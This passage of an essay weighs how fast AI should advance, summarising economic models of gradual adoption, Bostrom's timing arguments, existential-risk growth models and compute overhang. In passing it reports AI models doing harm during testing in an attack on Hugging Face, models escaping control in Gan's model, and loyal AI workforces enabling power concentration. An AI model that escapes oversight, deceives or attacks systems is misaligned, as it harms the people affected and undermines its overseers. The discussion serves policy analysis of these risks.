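Miles Brundage, another contributor, expects speed to increase the risk because it encourages developers to cut corners. He points out that AI companies used to hold back some models for many months, but by 2025 they often gave outside testers only days or weeks. He acknowledges that some of that change came from more efficient testing.

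Kreps assumes that governments can observe one another's progress reasonably well, and much of the benefit she describes comes from that openness rather than from speed. A slow transition in which rivals shared test results and let each other track their computing power would have less of the ambiguity she fears. Speed might reduce openness, since a company or government in a close race has more reason to keep its methods secret. Her argument is stronger against a slow, secret transition, which is a real possibility even though the United States and China held talks about AI in 2026.

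### Power inside a country

The commitment problem can also arise within a country. Powell notes that other scholars' models of coups and civil wars depend on the same large, rapid shifts. He also describes a government that chooses a foreign war because victory would help it stay in office, even though the country would do better with peace. A ruling party might have this motive if AI were about to weaken it at home.

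AI could also make a few people much more powerful than everyone else. A government today relies on soldiers to obey orders and on officials to carry out its policies, and either can refuse. Fearon cites a warning by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar that a head of state, a general or the head of an AI company could build an AI workforce loyal to one person, perhaps secretly. Such a leader could promise to continue respecting elections and courts, but would have less and less need to keep the promise.

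Fast progress would increase the advantage of whoever was ahead. If AI capabilities double every year, a developer with a six-month lead has systems 1.4 times as capable as its nearest rival's. If they double every month, the same lead makes its systems 64 times as capable. American presidential elections would still come every four years, so a ten-year takeoff would include at least two, but a one-year takeoff would have a three-in-four chance of including none.

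A state that is losing power can go to war, but citizens have to organise before they can resist. A very fast concentration of power might therefore cause little open conflict and still be almost impossible to reverse. Forethought's MacAskill and Moorhouse want to establish safeguards against such concentration before AI progress accelerates, including measures to keep the best AI available to many different groups.

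Hendrycks and colleagues describe how people could hand control to AI through many small decisions, each of which saves time or money. A company or government might slowly accumulate power in the same way, without doing anything alarming enough to unite its opponents. Those opponents would have more time to act than in a fast takeoff, but might not notice the danger until they had lost much of their ability to resist.

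## Economic models of the best speed

The arguments about unrest and war support slowing technological change, but they don't establish how much to slow it or what people would give up by doing so. A few economists have tried to answer both questions with models. Their conclusions differ because they make different assumptions about why fast change does harm. In one model, displaced workers can't find new jobs quickly, while in others the technology may be dangerous in ways nobody has discovered yet.

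### Workers who are slow to move

Lehr and Restrepo (2024), in *Optimal Gradualism*, model an economy as a set of islands, each representing a type of job. A new technology arrives that can do the work on some islands, and it gets cheaper every year. Wages on those islands fall with its price, because no employer will pay a worker more than the technology costs for the same work. Workers elsewhere gain because goods get cheaper. Workers on the disrupted islands leave at a constant rate, which represents the time it takes to find another job or learn another trade. In the long run they have all left, and everyone earns more than before.

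Lehr and Restrepo used American workers' wage losses to estimate how quickly workers leave disrupted jobs. People who held routine jobs in 1985, such as clerks and production workers, had 16% slower wage growth by 2007 than similar people in other jobs. They would have lost much less if they could have moved easily, so Lehr and Restrepo estimated that only about 2.7% of workers a year moved out of disrupted routine jobs. Workers exposed to Chinese imports had lost about half a year's pay by 2007, and their estimated rate was 1.8%.

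If 2.7% of the workers still in disrupted jobs leave each year, it would take 26 years for half of them to leave. At 1.8%, it would take more than 38 years. The model also replaces 2% of workers each year with younger people who start in other jobs, which shortens these times to about 15 and 18 years. Even these times are longer than the decade or less in which a technology can change an industry.

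### Why a temporary tax helps

Suppose a worker earns 100 and a machine can now do the same job for 80. The wage falls to 80. If the government puts a 10% tax on the machine, the machine costs employers 88 and the wage rises to 88. The tax wastes some resources because employers use fewer machines. But the machines they give up under a small tax were barely worth using, so little is lost. Doubling a small tax roughly doubles the help to workers and quadruples the waste. A small tax is therefore better than none, but a high tax can do more harm than good.

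Lehr and Restrepo's formula for the best tax at each date multiplies three quantities for every type of job and adds up the results:

- the wages paid in that type of job, divided by total spending on the new technology
- how much more an extra dollar is worth to those workers than to the average person
- the percentage by which their wages fall when use of the technology rises by 1%

The tax should be high at first, when many workers are still in disrupted jobs and have lost a lot of income. As they leave those jobs, the tax helps fewer people, so it should fall, eventually to zero. Lehr and Restrepo put the best tax on the automation of routine jobs at 7.5–10% between 1985 and 1995, and the best tax on Chinese imports at 5–10% between 1991 and 2000. In the scenario with the quickest phase-out, the automation tax would have fallen to 1% by 2020 and the import tax to 1% by 2005. Some of their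 scenarios start with taxes as high as 16%.

If workers can save, the best policy holds back the new technology almost completely for four or five years. This amounts to announcing the technology in advance and promising not to use it until people have had time to prepare. Toner's adaptation buffer is similar, except that Toner wanted the time for repairing defences, while these workers use it to save money and look for other jobs.

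Without the tax, automation of routine jobs lowered the disrupted workers' lifetime consumption by 1–3% and raised everyone else's by about 8%. The best tax raises the disrupted workers' figure by two to four percentage points and lowers everyone else's by one or two. About 28% of workers are on disrupted islands, so the gains and losses roughly cancel out if you add them up. The case for the tax therefore depends on giving more weight to a dollar that goes to someone whose income has fallen. Most utilitarians would do that, but somebody who cares only about total output would have no reason to support the tax.

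A government that could identify displaced workers would do better to pay them directly than to tax the machines. Targeting them is hard in practice. The United States has a programme for workers displaced by trade, but its payments rose by less than one cent for each dollar of income lost to Chinese competition. Raising benefits for everyone on a low income is less targeted, because most recipients haven't been displaced, and it may lead some to work less. The tax can also discourage workers from changing jobs, because it keeps wages higher in the disrupted ones. When Lehr and Restrepo account for this, they recommend removing the tax sooner and, in some scenarios, subsidising the technology later to encourage the remaining workers to leave.

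### Colombia's rapid opening to trade

Lehr and Restrepo also apply their formula to reforms, which governments can speed up or slow down more easily than inventions. In 1990 Colombia began removing its trade barriers. The original plan was gradual, but officials worried that firms wouldn't believe in a slow reform and that opponents might stop it halfway. The government instead cut effective tariffs, which include surcharges and other barriers, by about 45 percentage points on average within two years. Imports rose from 10% of GDP in 1989 to 15% in 1993.

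An estimated 3% of workers left the affected jobs each year. At that rate, Colombia should have cut tariffs sharply at first but kept about a quarter of the original protection until 2000. The rapid reform would have been right only if about 20% of workers had moved each year. Under it, the disrupted workers, 3.4% of the workforce, lost the equivalent of 10–12% of their consumption, while everyone else gained 2.4%. A slower reform would have reduced the disrupted workers' losses by one or two percentage points and everyone else's gain by 0.1 to 0.2 points.

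In the model, a government always finishes a ten-year reform, so the calculation leaves out the risk that led officials to hurry. A real government might lose an election in the third year, and the protected industries would have seven more years to lobby for keeping the remaining tariffs. If a slow reform had a substantial chance of failing, officials may have been right to choose the fast one, even though it was harder on workers. A temporary tax on AI could have the opposite problem, because a government that came to rely on the revenue might never remove it.

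### Slower adoption and slower invention

None of this shows that society would benefit if engineers invented the machines more slowly. Suppose there is no tax, but slower research means the machine costs 88 to make instead of 80. The worker's wage is 88, as it was with the tax. But with the tax, the government collects the extra 8 and can give it back to people, whereas with slower research, the worse machine uses up the 8 in extra materials and labour.

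Lehr and Restrepo tested the effect of slower progress by making the technologies behind automation and Chinese imports improve 50% more slowly but eventually reach the same level. Even without taxes to protect workers, the slower path reduced welfare by the equivalent of 0.42% of consumption for automation and 0.05% for Chinese imports. With the best taxes in place, faster progress always helps in their model, because a government can use a tax to reproduce the effects of slower progress and keep the revenue.

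Without those taxes, fast progress could be beneficial or harmful. Lehr and Restrepo show that it is more likely to be beneficial if displaced workers don't become much poorer than others, they find new work quickly, and the technology improves slowly at first. AI might meet none of these conditions. Their estimates also ignore congestion in retraining, such as when a college that can teach 500 people a year suddenly gets 5,000 applicants. So the finding that slower invention wouldn't have helped is good evidence about two past shocks, but it may not hold for a technology that displaces many more people at once.

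Two newer models include harms that Lehr and Restrepo leave out. In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025), beginners learn by working with experts. Better automation raises output immediately, but if experts use machines instead of taking on beginners, fewer people learn the trade and later generations are worse off. The long-run loss outweighs the immediate gain if people care enough about the future. The harm comes from adopting the technology rather than inventing it, because experts could still work in the old way after the invention.

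*Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) describes how AI could cause an economic contraction if its capabilities grow rapidly, institutions adapt slowly and governments redistribute too little. The contraction's depth and length depend on how quickly governments respond. Because the danger comes from AI improving faster than institutions adapt, a government could avoid the contraction by responding faster as well as by slowing AI. Lehr and Restrepo's model rules out such a contraction by assuming that everyone always has work.

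### Waiting to find out whether a technology is dangerous

Lehr and Restrepo assume that the technology is safe and that people know what it will do. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, drop these assumptions. In their model, each industry can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster but may cause a disaster, such as mass disinformation or a wave of cyberattacks. If the disaster happens, every industry using the new technology suffers damage in proportion to how capable the technology has become, and some can't switch back. Schools, for instance, might be unable to get rid of chatbots even after learning that they harm pupils' education.

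Nobody knows at the start whether a new technology will cause a disaster, but people become more confident that it won't with each year that passes without one. If μ is the probability they give to a disaster and λ is the annual rate at which it would arrive if it is coming, then μ falls by λμ(1 − μ) a year. With λ at 5%, μ falls from 20% to 10% after about 16 years without a disaster. It makes sense to adopt the technology first in the industries where a disaster would do least damage, and in others as μ falls.

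An industry should switch if its damage would be below a threshold, L. In the published version of the paper, L satisfies:

(L − α)/(ρ − gₙ) = (α − r)/(μλη) − r/(ρ − gₒ)

Here α is the new technology's advantage in that type of work, and r is the quality of the old technology as a fraction of the new one's. (Acemoglu and Lensman write r as e^(−q), where q is the quality gap on a logarithmic scale.) gₙ and gₒ are the growth rates of the new and old technologies, ρ is the discount rate, and η is the chance that an industry can't switch back. The formula applies to dangers large enough that an industry would want to abandon the new technology after a disaster.

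Suppose α is 1, the discount rate is 5%, the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 3%, and the quality gap q is 0.2, which makes r about 0.82. Suppose also that μ is 20%, λ is 5% and η is 50%. An industry that switches produces 1 a year instead of 0.82, a gain of 0.18. Each year it runs a 0.5% risk (0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5) of a disaster it can't escape.

If the industry got stuck, it would lose all the output it could have produced with the old technology, which is worth 0.82/0.03, or about 27. It would also suffer damage every year. If the damage were twice its output, the net loss would be 1 a year at first and would grow by 3% a year, which is worth 1/0.02, or 50. The expected loss from switching now is therefore 0.5% of 77, or 0.39 a year, which is more than the gain of 0.18, so this industry should wait. The expected loss equals the gain when the damage is about 1.18 times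 output.

The table shows how the threshold changes. The last column uses Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that industries' potential damages are spread evenly between one and five times their output.

| Situation | Belief in a disaster | Growth of new technology | Damage threshold | Industries that should switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20% | 3% | 1.18 | 4% |
| At the start | 20% | 4% | 1.09 | 2% |
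| After 16 quiet years, quality gap unchanged | 10% | 3% | 1.90 | 23% |
| After 16 quiet years, quality gap growing | 10% | 3% | 2.97 | 49% |
| After 16 quiet years, quality gap growing | 10% | 4% | 2.43 | 36% |

Surprisingly, fewer industries should switch when the new technology improves faster. The damage it can do grows with its capabilities, so that rises faster too. With a 5% discount rate, a net loss that starts at 1 a year and grows at 4% has a present value of 1/0.01, or 100, twice as much as at 3% growth. A short delay also sacrifices a smaller share of the technology's benefits, because more of them lie in the distant future. Faster growth widens the quality gap, which favours switching, but this can outweigh the need for caution only in the early years.

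The result reverses for small dangers. If an industry would still produce more than the damage it suffered, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner. But if the size of the damage is uncertain, even a small chance that it will be large justifies waiting longer.

Using illustrative numbers of their own, Acemoglu and Lensman find that full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8%. A different guess about the chance of disaster would change these results a lot. The model also requires the technology to grow more slowly than the discount rate, so it can't be applied directly to the explosive growth that some forecasters expect from AI.

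### Why firms adopt too early

Left alone, firms in this model switch too soon because they ignore damage to other people. Suppose a disaster would do damage equal to twice an industry's output, but the firm would bear only half of it. In the example above, the firm would gain 0.18 a year by switching and expect to lose only 0.14, so it would switch immediately, even though the expected loss to society is 0.39. A tax of 0.25 a year, a quarter of the firm's output, would make it take the full expected loss into account.

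A single tax on every industry might not be enough, because it would delay them all without changing which ones adopt the technology first. A social media company, for example, might earn a lot from AI that spreads disinformation and be among the first to adopt it when it should be among the last. Acemoglu and Lensman also suggest a regulatory sandbox, in which low-risk industries can use the technology freely while high-risk ones have to wait until a set date. The government needs to know roughly which uses are dangerous, but not the exact damage in each industry.

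The weakest assumption in the model is that every year without harm is reassuring. Like the ten harmless generations of AI, such years are not reassuring if the danger begins only at a higher level of capability. A regulator who followed the rule would relax as capabilities approached the dangerous level. To avoid this, the regulator would have to treat a large jump in capability as a new technology and start again with a higher estimate of the risk.

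### Learning by using the technology

Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that people learn about the danger at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024) calls this lab learning in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, and also considers the case where people can learn only by using AI. In that case, a regulator who delays adoption also delays the discovery of any harm.

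Gans's model has two periods. Full adoption brings a benefit b in each period and, if AI is harmful, damage d, which is larger than b. A regulator thinks AI is harmful with probability μ. If it is, the chance of finding out by the end of the first period equals the share of potential uses in which it has been adopted. The regulator therefore learns nothing without some adoption, and needs full adoption to be sure of finding out.

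Suppose that adoption is reversible, so the regulator can withdraw AI if it proves harmful. Full adoption has an expected value of b − μd in the first period. In the second, the regulator keeps AI only if it is safe, which is worth (1 − μ)b, discounted by a factor δ. Full adoption is worthwhile if the total is positive, which means:

μ < (1 + δ)b/(d + δb)

(The January 2024 draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, but its own algebra gives a plus.)

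If the benefit is 1, the damage is 4 and the discount factor is 0.9, a regulator who couldn't learn anything would adopt AI only if the chance of harm was below 25%. Learning by use raises the limit to about 39%. At a 30% chance of harm, the regulator expects to lose 0.2 in the first period but gain 0.63 in the second, after discounting, because there is a 70% chance that AI is safe. Adoption is therefore worthwhile despite the expected first-period loss.

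If adoption is irreversible, full adoption at the same 30% loses 0.2 in the first period and another 0.18 in the second. Even the best partial rollout, to about 38% of uses, has a slightly negative expected value. The next table also covers the case where a laboratory test could settle the question by the end of the first period without anyone using AI.

| How people learn | Can adoption be reversed? | Adopt fully now | Wait one period | Better choice |
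|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only by use | Yes | 0.43 | 0 | Adopt |
| Only by use | No | −0.38 | 0 | Wait |
| By testing | Yes | 0.43 | 0.63 | Wait |
| By testing | No | −0.38 | 0.63 | Wait |

For some values of μ, adopting immediately is the better choice only when people have to learn by use and can reverse the decision. A regulator who thought from the start that AI was probably beneficial would also adopt it in the third case, because there would be no reason to give up the first period's benefits. Irreversibility makes such a regulator more cautious. Even for a slightly pessimistic regulator, it can be worth adopting a little AI irreversibly if a small trial might reveal that it is safe.

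Gans gives reasons to think that laboratory tests miss some harms and benefits. A test of chatbots in schools might find that they make assessment harder and discourage pupils, but miss new ways of learning that take several years to develop. A social media algorithm might look harmless in a short trial but change people's behaviour once millions use it.

The same examples show a problem with learning by use. In Gans's model, full adoption reveals any harm by the next period, when the regulator can still act. But a harm that takes years to appear may be hard to reverse by the time anyone notices it, as in Collingridge's dilemma. Gans recognises part of this problem and recommends funding several approaches to AI, so that a safer one is available if the dominant one turns out badly.

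### A speed limit that follows the evidence

Several models from 2025 and 2026 combine learning by use with learning over time. *Gradual learning from incremental actions* (Laiho, Murto and Salmi, 2025) models people who each choose when to adopt a technology and cannot reverse the decision. Feedback from earlier adopters arrives gradually. Adopting today helps everyone learn sooner, but waiting lets a person use what others discover. People ignore the value of the information they provide to others, so a free market might experiment too little. This effect opposes the one Acemoglu and Lensman describe, in which firms adopt too quickly because they ignore the harm to others, and either effect could be larger.

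Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that a regulator first choose whether to release an AI system immediately or test it in a limited trial. After a trial, the regulator decides whether to release or withdraw the system. They find that a tax can't do as well, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator can't see what each of them believes. Project Glasswing was a little like their limited trial, though its main purpose was to give defenders time rather than to find out whether the model was dangerous.

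*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) presents the most general of these models. A company decides how far to scale up a technology and can't scale it back down. Scaling up can mean developing the technology further as well as deploying it more widely, so this model, unlike the others, can also cover the pace of invention. The company learns by scaling up and by waiting. It may know more than the regulator, and it is more willing to take risks than society is, perhaps because it would get much of the gain and bear little of the harm.

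Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator should cap the technology's scale at each date and adjust the cap as evidence comes in. A health regulator might let AI write 5% of prescriptions in the first year, for instance, and raise the limit to 20% in the second if no serious errors have appeared. This guarantees that society does at least as well as if the regulator had made every decision itself. The company always wants to take more risk than society does, so if it chooses to stay below the cap, society would want it to hold back too.

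When the technology can take only a finite number of levels, the cap is also the only policy that both provides this guarantee and never gives the regulator a reason to abandon it later. That matters because companies may ignore a rule they expect the regulator to drop. Koh and Sanguanmoo add that waiting gives people time to make a technology safer, through new laws or safety research, and that their result still holds when they include this. They assume that harms are harder to reduce once a technology is used on a large scale.

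Koh and Sanguanmoo acknowledge that their proof leaves open how high the cap should be, who should set it and how anyone would enforce it. They also wrote on 2 June 2026 that the pause proposed in 2023 looked premature in hindsight, because more powerful AI hadn't caused significant harm and had taught people a lot. OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face the following month. Their approach handles such news better than a fixed pause does, because a regulator could leave the cap loose in quiet years and tighten it after an attack.

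### The assumption that decides

Whether to wait or adopt a new technology depends mainly on whether people can discover its harms without widespread use. If they can, Acemoglu and Lensman's advice to wait is usually right for serious dangers. Otherwise, people learn nothing by waiting, and Gans's case for adopting sooner is stronger if they can reverse the decision.

AI can cause both kinds of harm. The attack on Hugging Face happened during testing, before the public had used OpenAI's models, whereas the harm from flattering chatbots emerged only through widespread use. It would therefore be consistent to demand long testing of a model's hacking ability while allowing quick trials of AI tutors. Releases also differ in how easily they can be reversed. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but nobody can recall one that people have already downloaded.

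Lehr and Restrepo's case for going slowly is based on lost wages. Everyone in their model can predict this harm, so the case doesn't depend on learning. The harm depends on how quickly workers can leave disrupted jobs. If 20% of workers could leave each year, there would be little reason to delay adoption, however people learned about other dangers.

Lehr and Restrepo, Acemoglu and Lensman, and Gans all assume that a technology does no harm until someone adopts it, and that a government can control who does. If both assumptions are true, researchers can work as fast as they like while the government limits use. Anyone who wants to slow AI research itself has to reject at least one of them. The attack on Hugging Face is evidence against the first assumption, because the models did harm while their developer was still testing them. The second is doubtful if publicly available AI is only months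 behind the best models, since a tax on adoption won't deter a criminal or a foreign army. Where a government can't control adoption, slower invention may be the only way to slow use, even though it gives up the revenue a tax would have raised.

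## What delay costs and when it backfires

Slower invention means less tax revenue, and if advanced AI would cure diseases, people will die during a delay who would otherwise have lived. A delay could also make a catastrophe more likely by keeping the world in a dangerous state for longer, causing a larger jump in AI later, or letting a less careful developer take the lead.

### Lives lost while waiting

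About 63 million people died in 2025, or 0.77% of a world population of around 8.2 billion (Ritchie and Mathieu, 2023, *How many people die and how many are born each year?*). Suppose a technology would either prevent every death from the day it arrived or kill everyone. Delaying it by a year would save more of the people now alive than would die during the delay only if it cut the chance of killing everyone by more than about 0.77 percentage points.

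The break-even point is lower if disaster is already likely, because the people who die during the delay would have lived only if the technology had gone well. If the risk is 50%, a cut of about 0.39 percentage points is enough. Waiting also loses half as many lives if the technology would prevent only half of all deaths. But the loss doesn't fall much if cures take ten years to reach everyone, because a year's delay pushes back every stage of the rollout by a year.

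Whether a year of safety work achieves such a cut depends on the initial risk. If that risk is 20% and the work removes a tenth of it, the risk falls by two percentage points, which easily justifies the delay. If the initial risk is 2%, the same work removes only 0.2 points.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. Bostrom considers only the interests of people now alive, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. Launching it immediately would then raise life expectancy as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below 97%. If it added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

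Those limits apply to a choice between launching now and never launching. If people can wait while safety improves, Bostrom's basic model gives the best length of time to wait:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

Here p₀ is the initial risk, r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the annual death rates before and after a successful launch. If the answer is negative, launching immediately is best.

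Bostrom sets the annual death rate, m₀, at 2.5%, because that rate, held constant, gives people 40 more years on average. But most people now alive will die decades from now, and only 0.77% die in a year. The model therefore makes a short delay look about three times as harmful as it is. The table shows the formula's results for both death rates, starting from a 20% risk.

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Best wait, 2.5% death rate | Best wait, 0.77% death rate |
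|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None |
| 10% | 8 months | 11 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 4.3 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.8 years |

Waiting achieves little if safety work hardly reduces the risk, and a short wait is enough if safety work is very fast. Between these extremes, the best length of wait depends heavily on the death rate. Eight months is too short, but eleven years is probably too long because the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they get older.

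In Bostrom's more detailed models, the speed of safety work changes over time. He expects it to be fastest just after AI reaches general human ability, when researchers can study the actual system and get its help. The fastest gains might last weeks or months, followed by about a year of fairly fast progress. He therefore recommends moving quickly to that point and then being ready to pause before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The mathematician Olle Häggström calls Bostrom's paper accelerationist and finds that position abhorrent. The label is partly fair, since in many scenarios Bostrom recommends reaching general AI sooner than it would otherwise arrive, but most also include a pause once it exists.

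### If future generations count

Bostrom had reached a very different conclusion two decades earlier by counting people who don't exist yet. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates that the galaxies in our region of space could support so many people that each second of delay in settling them loses more than ten trillion potential lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses only a tiny fraction of the potential lives, while extinction loses all of them. Bostrom concluded that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

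At that rate, a year's delay needs to cut the risk by only one ten-millionth of a percentage point to be worthwhile, rather than by 0.77 points. Even someone who gave future people a thousandth of the weight of present people would still favour safety over speed, because there could be so many future people.

The two papers are compatible because they answer different questions. The earlier one already said that anyone concerned only with existing people would have to balance the risk of catastrophe against the risk of dying of old age. According to a note at the top of the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom had also planned to analyse the question from the perspective of reducing existential risk, but left this out for length.

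The lost benefits are a strong objection to delay if existing people matter much more than potential ones, if the delay would hold back cures for most causes of death, and if a year of safety work would achieve little. Even if AI turns out to be very good at medicine, many of those cures might still arrive on time, because a limit on the most powerful general systems might leave researchers free to develop drugs with specialised AI.

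### More time in a dangerous state

Lost time hardly matters to someone who cares mostly about future generations, but they should still oppose a delay that makes extinction more likely. Whether a delay does so depends partly on the kind of risk. State risk lasts as long as a dangerous situation does. For example, a world with large nuclear arsenals runs some risk of nuclear war every year. Transition risk, also called step risk, comes from doing something new, such as the first atomic test.

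Suppose a dangerous stage of technology carries a 0.5% risk of catastrophe each year. Passing through it in 20 years carries a total risk of about 10%, and taking 40 years raises this to 18%. Suppose instead that the danger comes from ten inventions that each carry a 1% risk when people first use them. The total is again about 10%, but taking 40 years rather than 20 doesn't change it unless people use the extra time to make the inventions safer.

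AI may carry both kinds of risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a developer whose existing systems could escape control at any time, and whose next system might be dangerous in ways nobody yet knows. A pause prevents the second danger while it lasts, but leaves people exposed to the existing systems.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that faster technological progress usually makes humanity safer in the long run. In their simplest model, the annual risk depends only on the level of technology, A. To get the total, they add up the annual risk at each level, δ(A), multiplied by the time spent there. The time spent at a level is one divided by the speed of progress, Ȧ:

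total risk = ∫ δ(A)/Ȧ dA

The total risk is a cumulative hazard, so it can exceed 1, and the chance of survival is e raised to minus the total. Doubling the speed of technological change halves the time spent at every level of technology, which halves the total. Faster change may bring dangerous technology sooner, but people also get past it sooner.

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, a catastrophe is eventually certain at any speed of progress unless the annual risk falls towards zero, and if it does fall, faster progress is safer. Stopping forever is therefore the worst choice, because people would face the same risk every year until a catastrophe happened. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that returning to the technology of 1924 might lower the annual risk, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

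Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect existential risk to fall eventually because people will pay more for safety as they get richer. An extra dollar of consumption will matter less to them, and staying alive will matter more. The annual risk first rises with technology and then falls as people spend more on protection, a pattern they call an existential risk Kuznets curve. In their model, humanity can survive indefinitely only if an extra dollar loses more than half its value whenever consumption doubles. Protection must also be effective enough that people can reduce the risk without becoming poorer.

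In an illustrative simulation with an assumed present risk of 0.1% a year, the chance of long-term survival is about 65%. Jumping ten years ahead raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. By this estimate, delaying all technology by a year would reduce the chance of survival by less than 0.1 percentage points, so even a small improvement in AI safety could make up for the delay.

### When faster progress adds risk

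The result can reverse for transition risk. In the second half of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the annual risk also depend on the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ. The table shows what happens if the speed of progress doubles and nobody takes extra precautions.

| ζ | Annual risk | Time taken | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unchanged | Halves | Halves |
| 1 | Doubles | Halves | Unchanged |
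| 2 | Quadruples | Halves | Doubles |

A value above 1 means that each invention is more dangerous when people rush it. This could be true of AI if developers skip tests or train the next model before they understand the last one's failures. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that faster progress can lower the total risk even when the value is above 1, provided governments respond with stricter safety rules. But this depends on one safety measure being able to cover many experiments at once. Monitoring sewage for new diseases works like that, whereas every laboratory needs its own protective equipment.

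A later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), concludes that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may be high. This is a good argument against stopping technological progress, but a weaker one against slowing AI, because their main result assumes that all technology speeds up or slows down together. They acknowledge that promoting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens could do more good than changing the speed of all technology. In one of their examples, safety measures improve on a fixed schedule while dangerous technology accelerates, and the acceleration makes catastrophe certain.

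The model also assumes that governments choose safety policy well. Carl Shulman, discussing an early draft titled *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, said that fear of being conquered can drive countries to spend on dangerous weapons however rich they are. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that a lack of coordination could keep people from reducing the risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy could overturn their result, but think the failure would have to be severe and lasting.

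AI might protect people from other dangers, such as engineered pandemics, so slowing it could leave them exposed for longer. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) concludes that delay tends to reduce total risk if the risk from AI is high compared with the sum of other existential risks, and tends to increase it otherwise. The effect of delay also depends on how fast safety work progresses. Suppose other dangers carry a 0.1% risk each year and superintelligence would end that risk. A year's delay is then worthwhile if it cuts the risk from AI by more than about 0.1 percentage points.

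This is a low bar if the risk from AI is 10% and a year's work removes a tenth of it, or one percentage point. But existing AI could make the wait more dangerous, for instance by helping terrorists design weapons. If the annual risk of waiting rose to 1%, it would cancel out the benefit of the safety work. The objection succeeds only if the time before superintelligence is about as dangerous as the problems people would use it to fix.

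### Pauses that end in a jump

A pause might gain less time than it seems to. If developers stop training larger models but companies keep making more and better chips, existing models fall further behind the models developers could build. This gap is called an overhang. It can also grow if researchers keep improving algorithms during the pause. Gan notes that the computing power used to train AI has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. If the supply of computing power kept growing at that rate through a two-year pause, developers could use 16 times as much when the pause ended.

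Suppose a dangerous capability is four years away and developers pause for two years. If they then continue at their old pace, it arrives in year six, two years later than it would have. If they catch up completely, it still arrives in year four, and people have to adapt to four years of progress in two. If they catch up halfway, it arrives in year five, and people have three years to adapt to the same progress. Like the late surge, a pause followed by complete catch-up has the same end date as the steady path but a much shorter takeoff.

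AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* considers it unrealistic that AI progress would catch up completely after a pause, because exciting new systems attract researchers who then improve AI further, and a pause would interrupt this. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* adds that an overhang is a side effect of a pause, so people who think it outweighs the time gained should have to show why. There also doesn't seem to be a clear precedent in another technology. These are reasons to doubt that a pause would be useless, but a partial overhang could still make the years after the pause more dangerous.

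Bostrom is also concerned that people would miss the chance to learn from weaker AI and adapt to it. That loss is greatest if the pause comes early. Developers who had paused in 2019 would have had only crude language models to study, and companies and schools would have had little reason to prepare for better ones. In an extreme case, a pause could last until ordinary computers were powerful enough to run dangerous models, which would then be almost impossible to control.

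A rule about what happens after the pause could prevent much of the jump. In Gan's model, a developer spends the pause on safety research and then follows its original path. Because computing power quadruples in a year, a developer that starts a year late can keep to its original pace with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use much of the rest for more safety research.

Gan applies the model to a scenario in which the risk of catastrophe is 75% if development goes ahead at full speed. With the pause and the extra safety research, the risk falls to 8%, even if safety research is only just productive enough for the plan to work. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services, because less computing power is left to serve them. The exact figures aren't reliable, since they come from forecasters' judgements and nobody has measured how much safety research reduces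 the risk. But the model shows that a stock of unused computing power needn't cause a jump if someone limits how much of it goes into making AI more capable.

Overhang, then, would make a pause harmful only if developers were able and allowed to catch up quickly, and if people learned less during the pause than they would have learned from the systems it held back.

### OpenAI's case for arriving early

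Overhang, the spare computing power that a new AI could exploit, was one of OpenAI's reasons for building AI early. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), Sam Altman wrote that many people at OpenAI thought short timelines with a slow takeoff were the safest combination. They expected AI that arrived soon to take off more slowly, because there would be less overhang, and they thought countries and companies would find it easier to coordinate. A slow takeoff would give people time to solve safety problems by experiment and to adapt. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* adds that a breakthrough in chips or a sudden increase in investment could make the overhang much larger later.

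Events since then partly support this view. Models improved gradually, which let researchers study deception and hacking in real systems and gave the public a chance to use AI before it became more dangerous. Amodei compared the 2023 models to bacteria, which suggests that much of the useful safety work had to wait for better models.

The argument about computing power looks weaker. It works best if the supply of chips grows at about the same rate however quickly AI improves. But although building AI early used up some spare computing power, successful models also attracted investors, who paid for far more data centres.

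We can't yet tell whether the AI takeoff will be slow, but OpenAI's pretraining loss began falling much faster in 2026. Fortune reported in September that OpenAI was running more experiments per researcher than at any time since it began counting in January 2025, and that AI agents now handled much of the troubleshooting. People still chose the research priorities, and agents needed human help at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took them four to eight hours. The takeoff is taking longer than days or weeks, but it doesn't look like it will last decades.

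Nobody can tell whether a later start by OpenAI would have led to an even faster takeoff, because there is no comparison case. The record on coordination is also mixed, since company heads backed a slowdown in September but their governments initially didn't. The 2023 argument was strongest on learning from weaker systems, which developers can do only if they leave enough time between systems.

### Handing the lead to a rival

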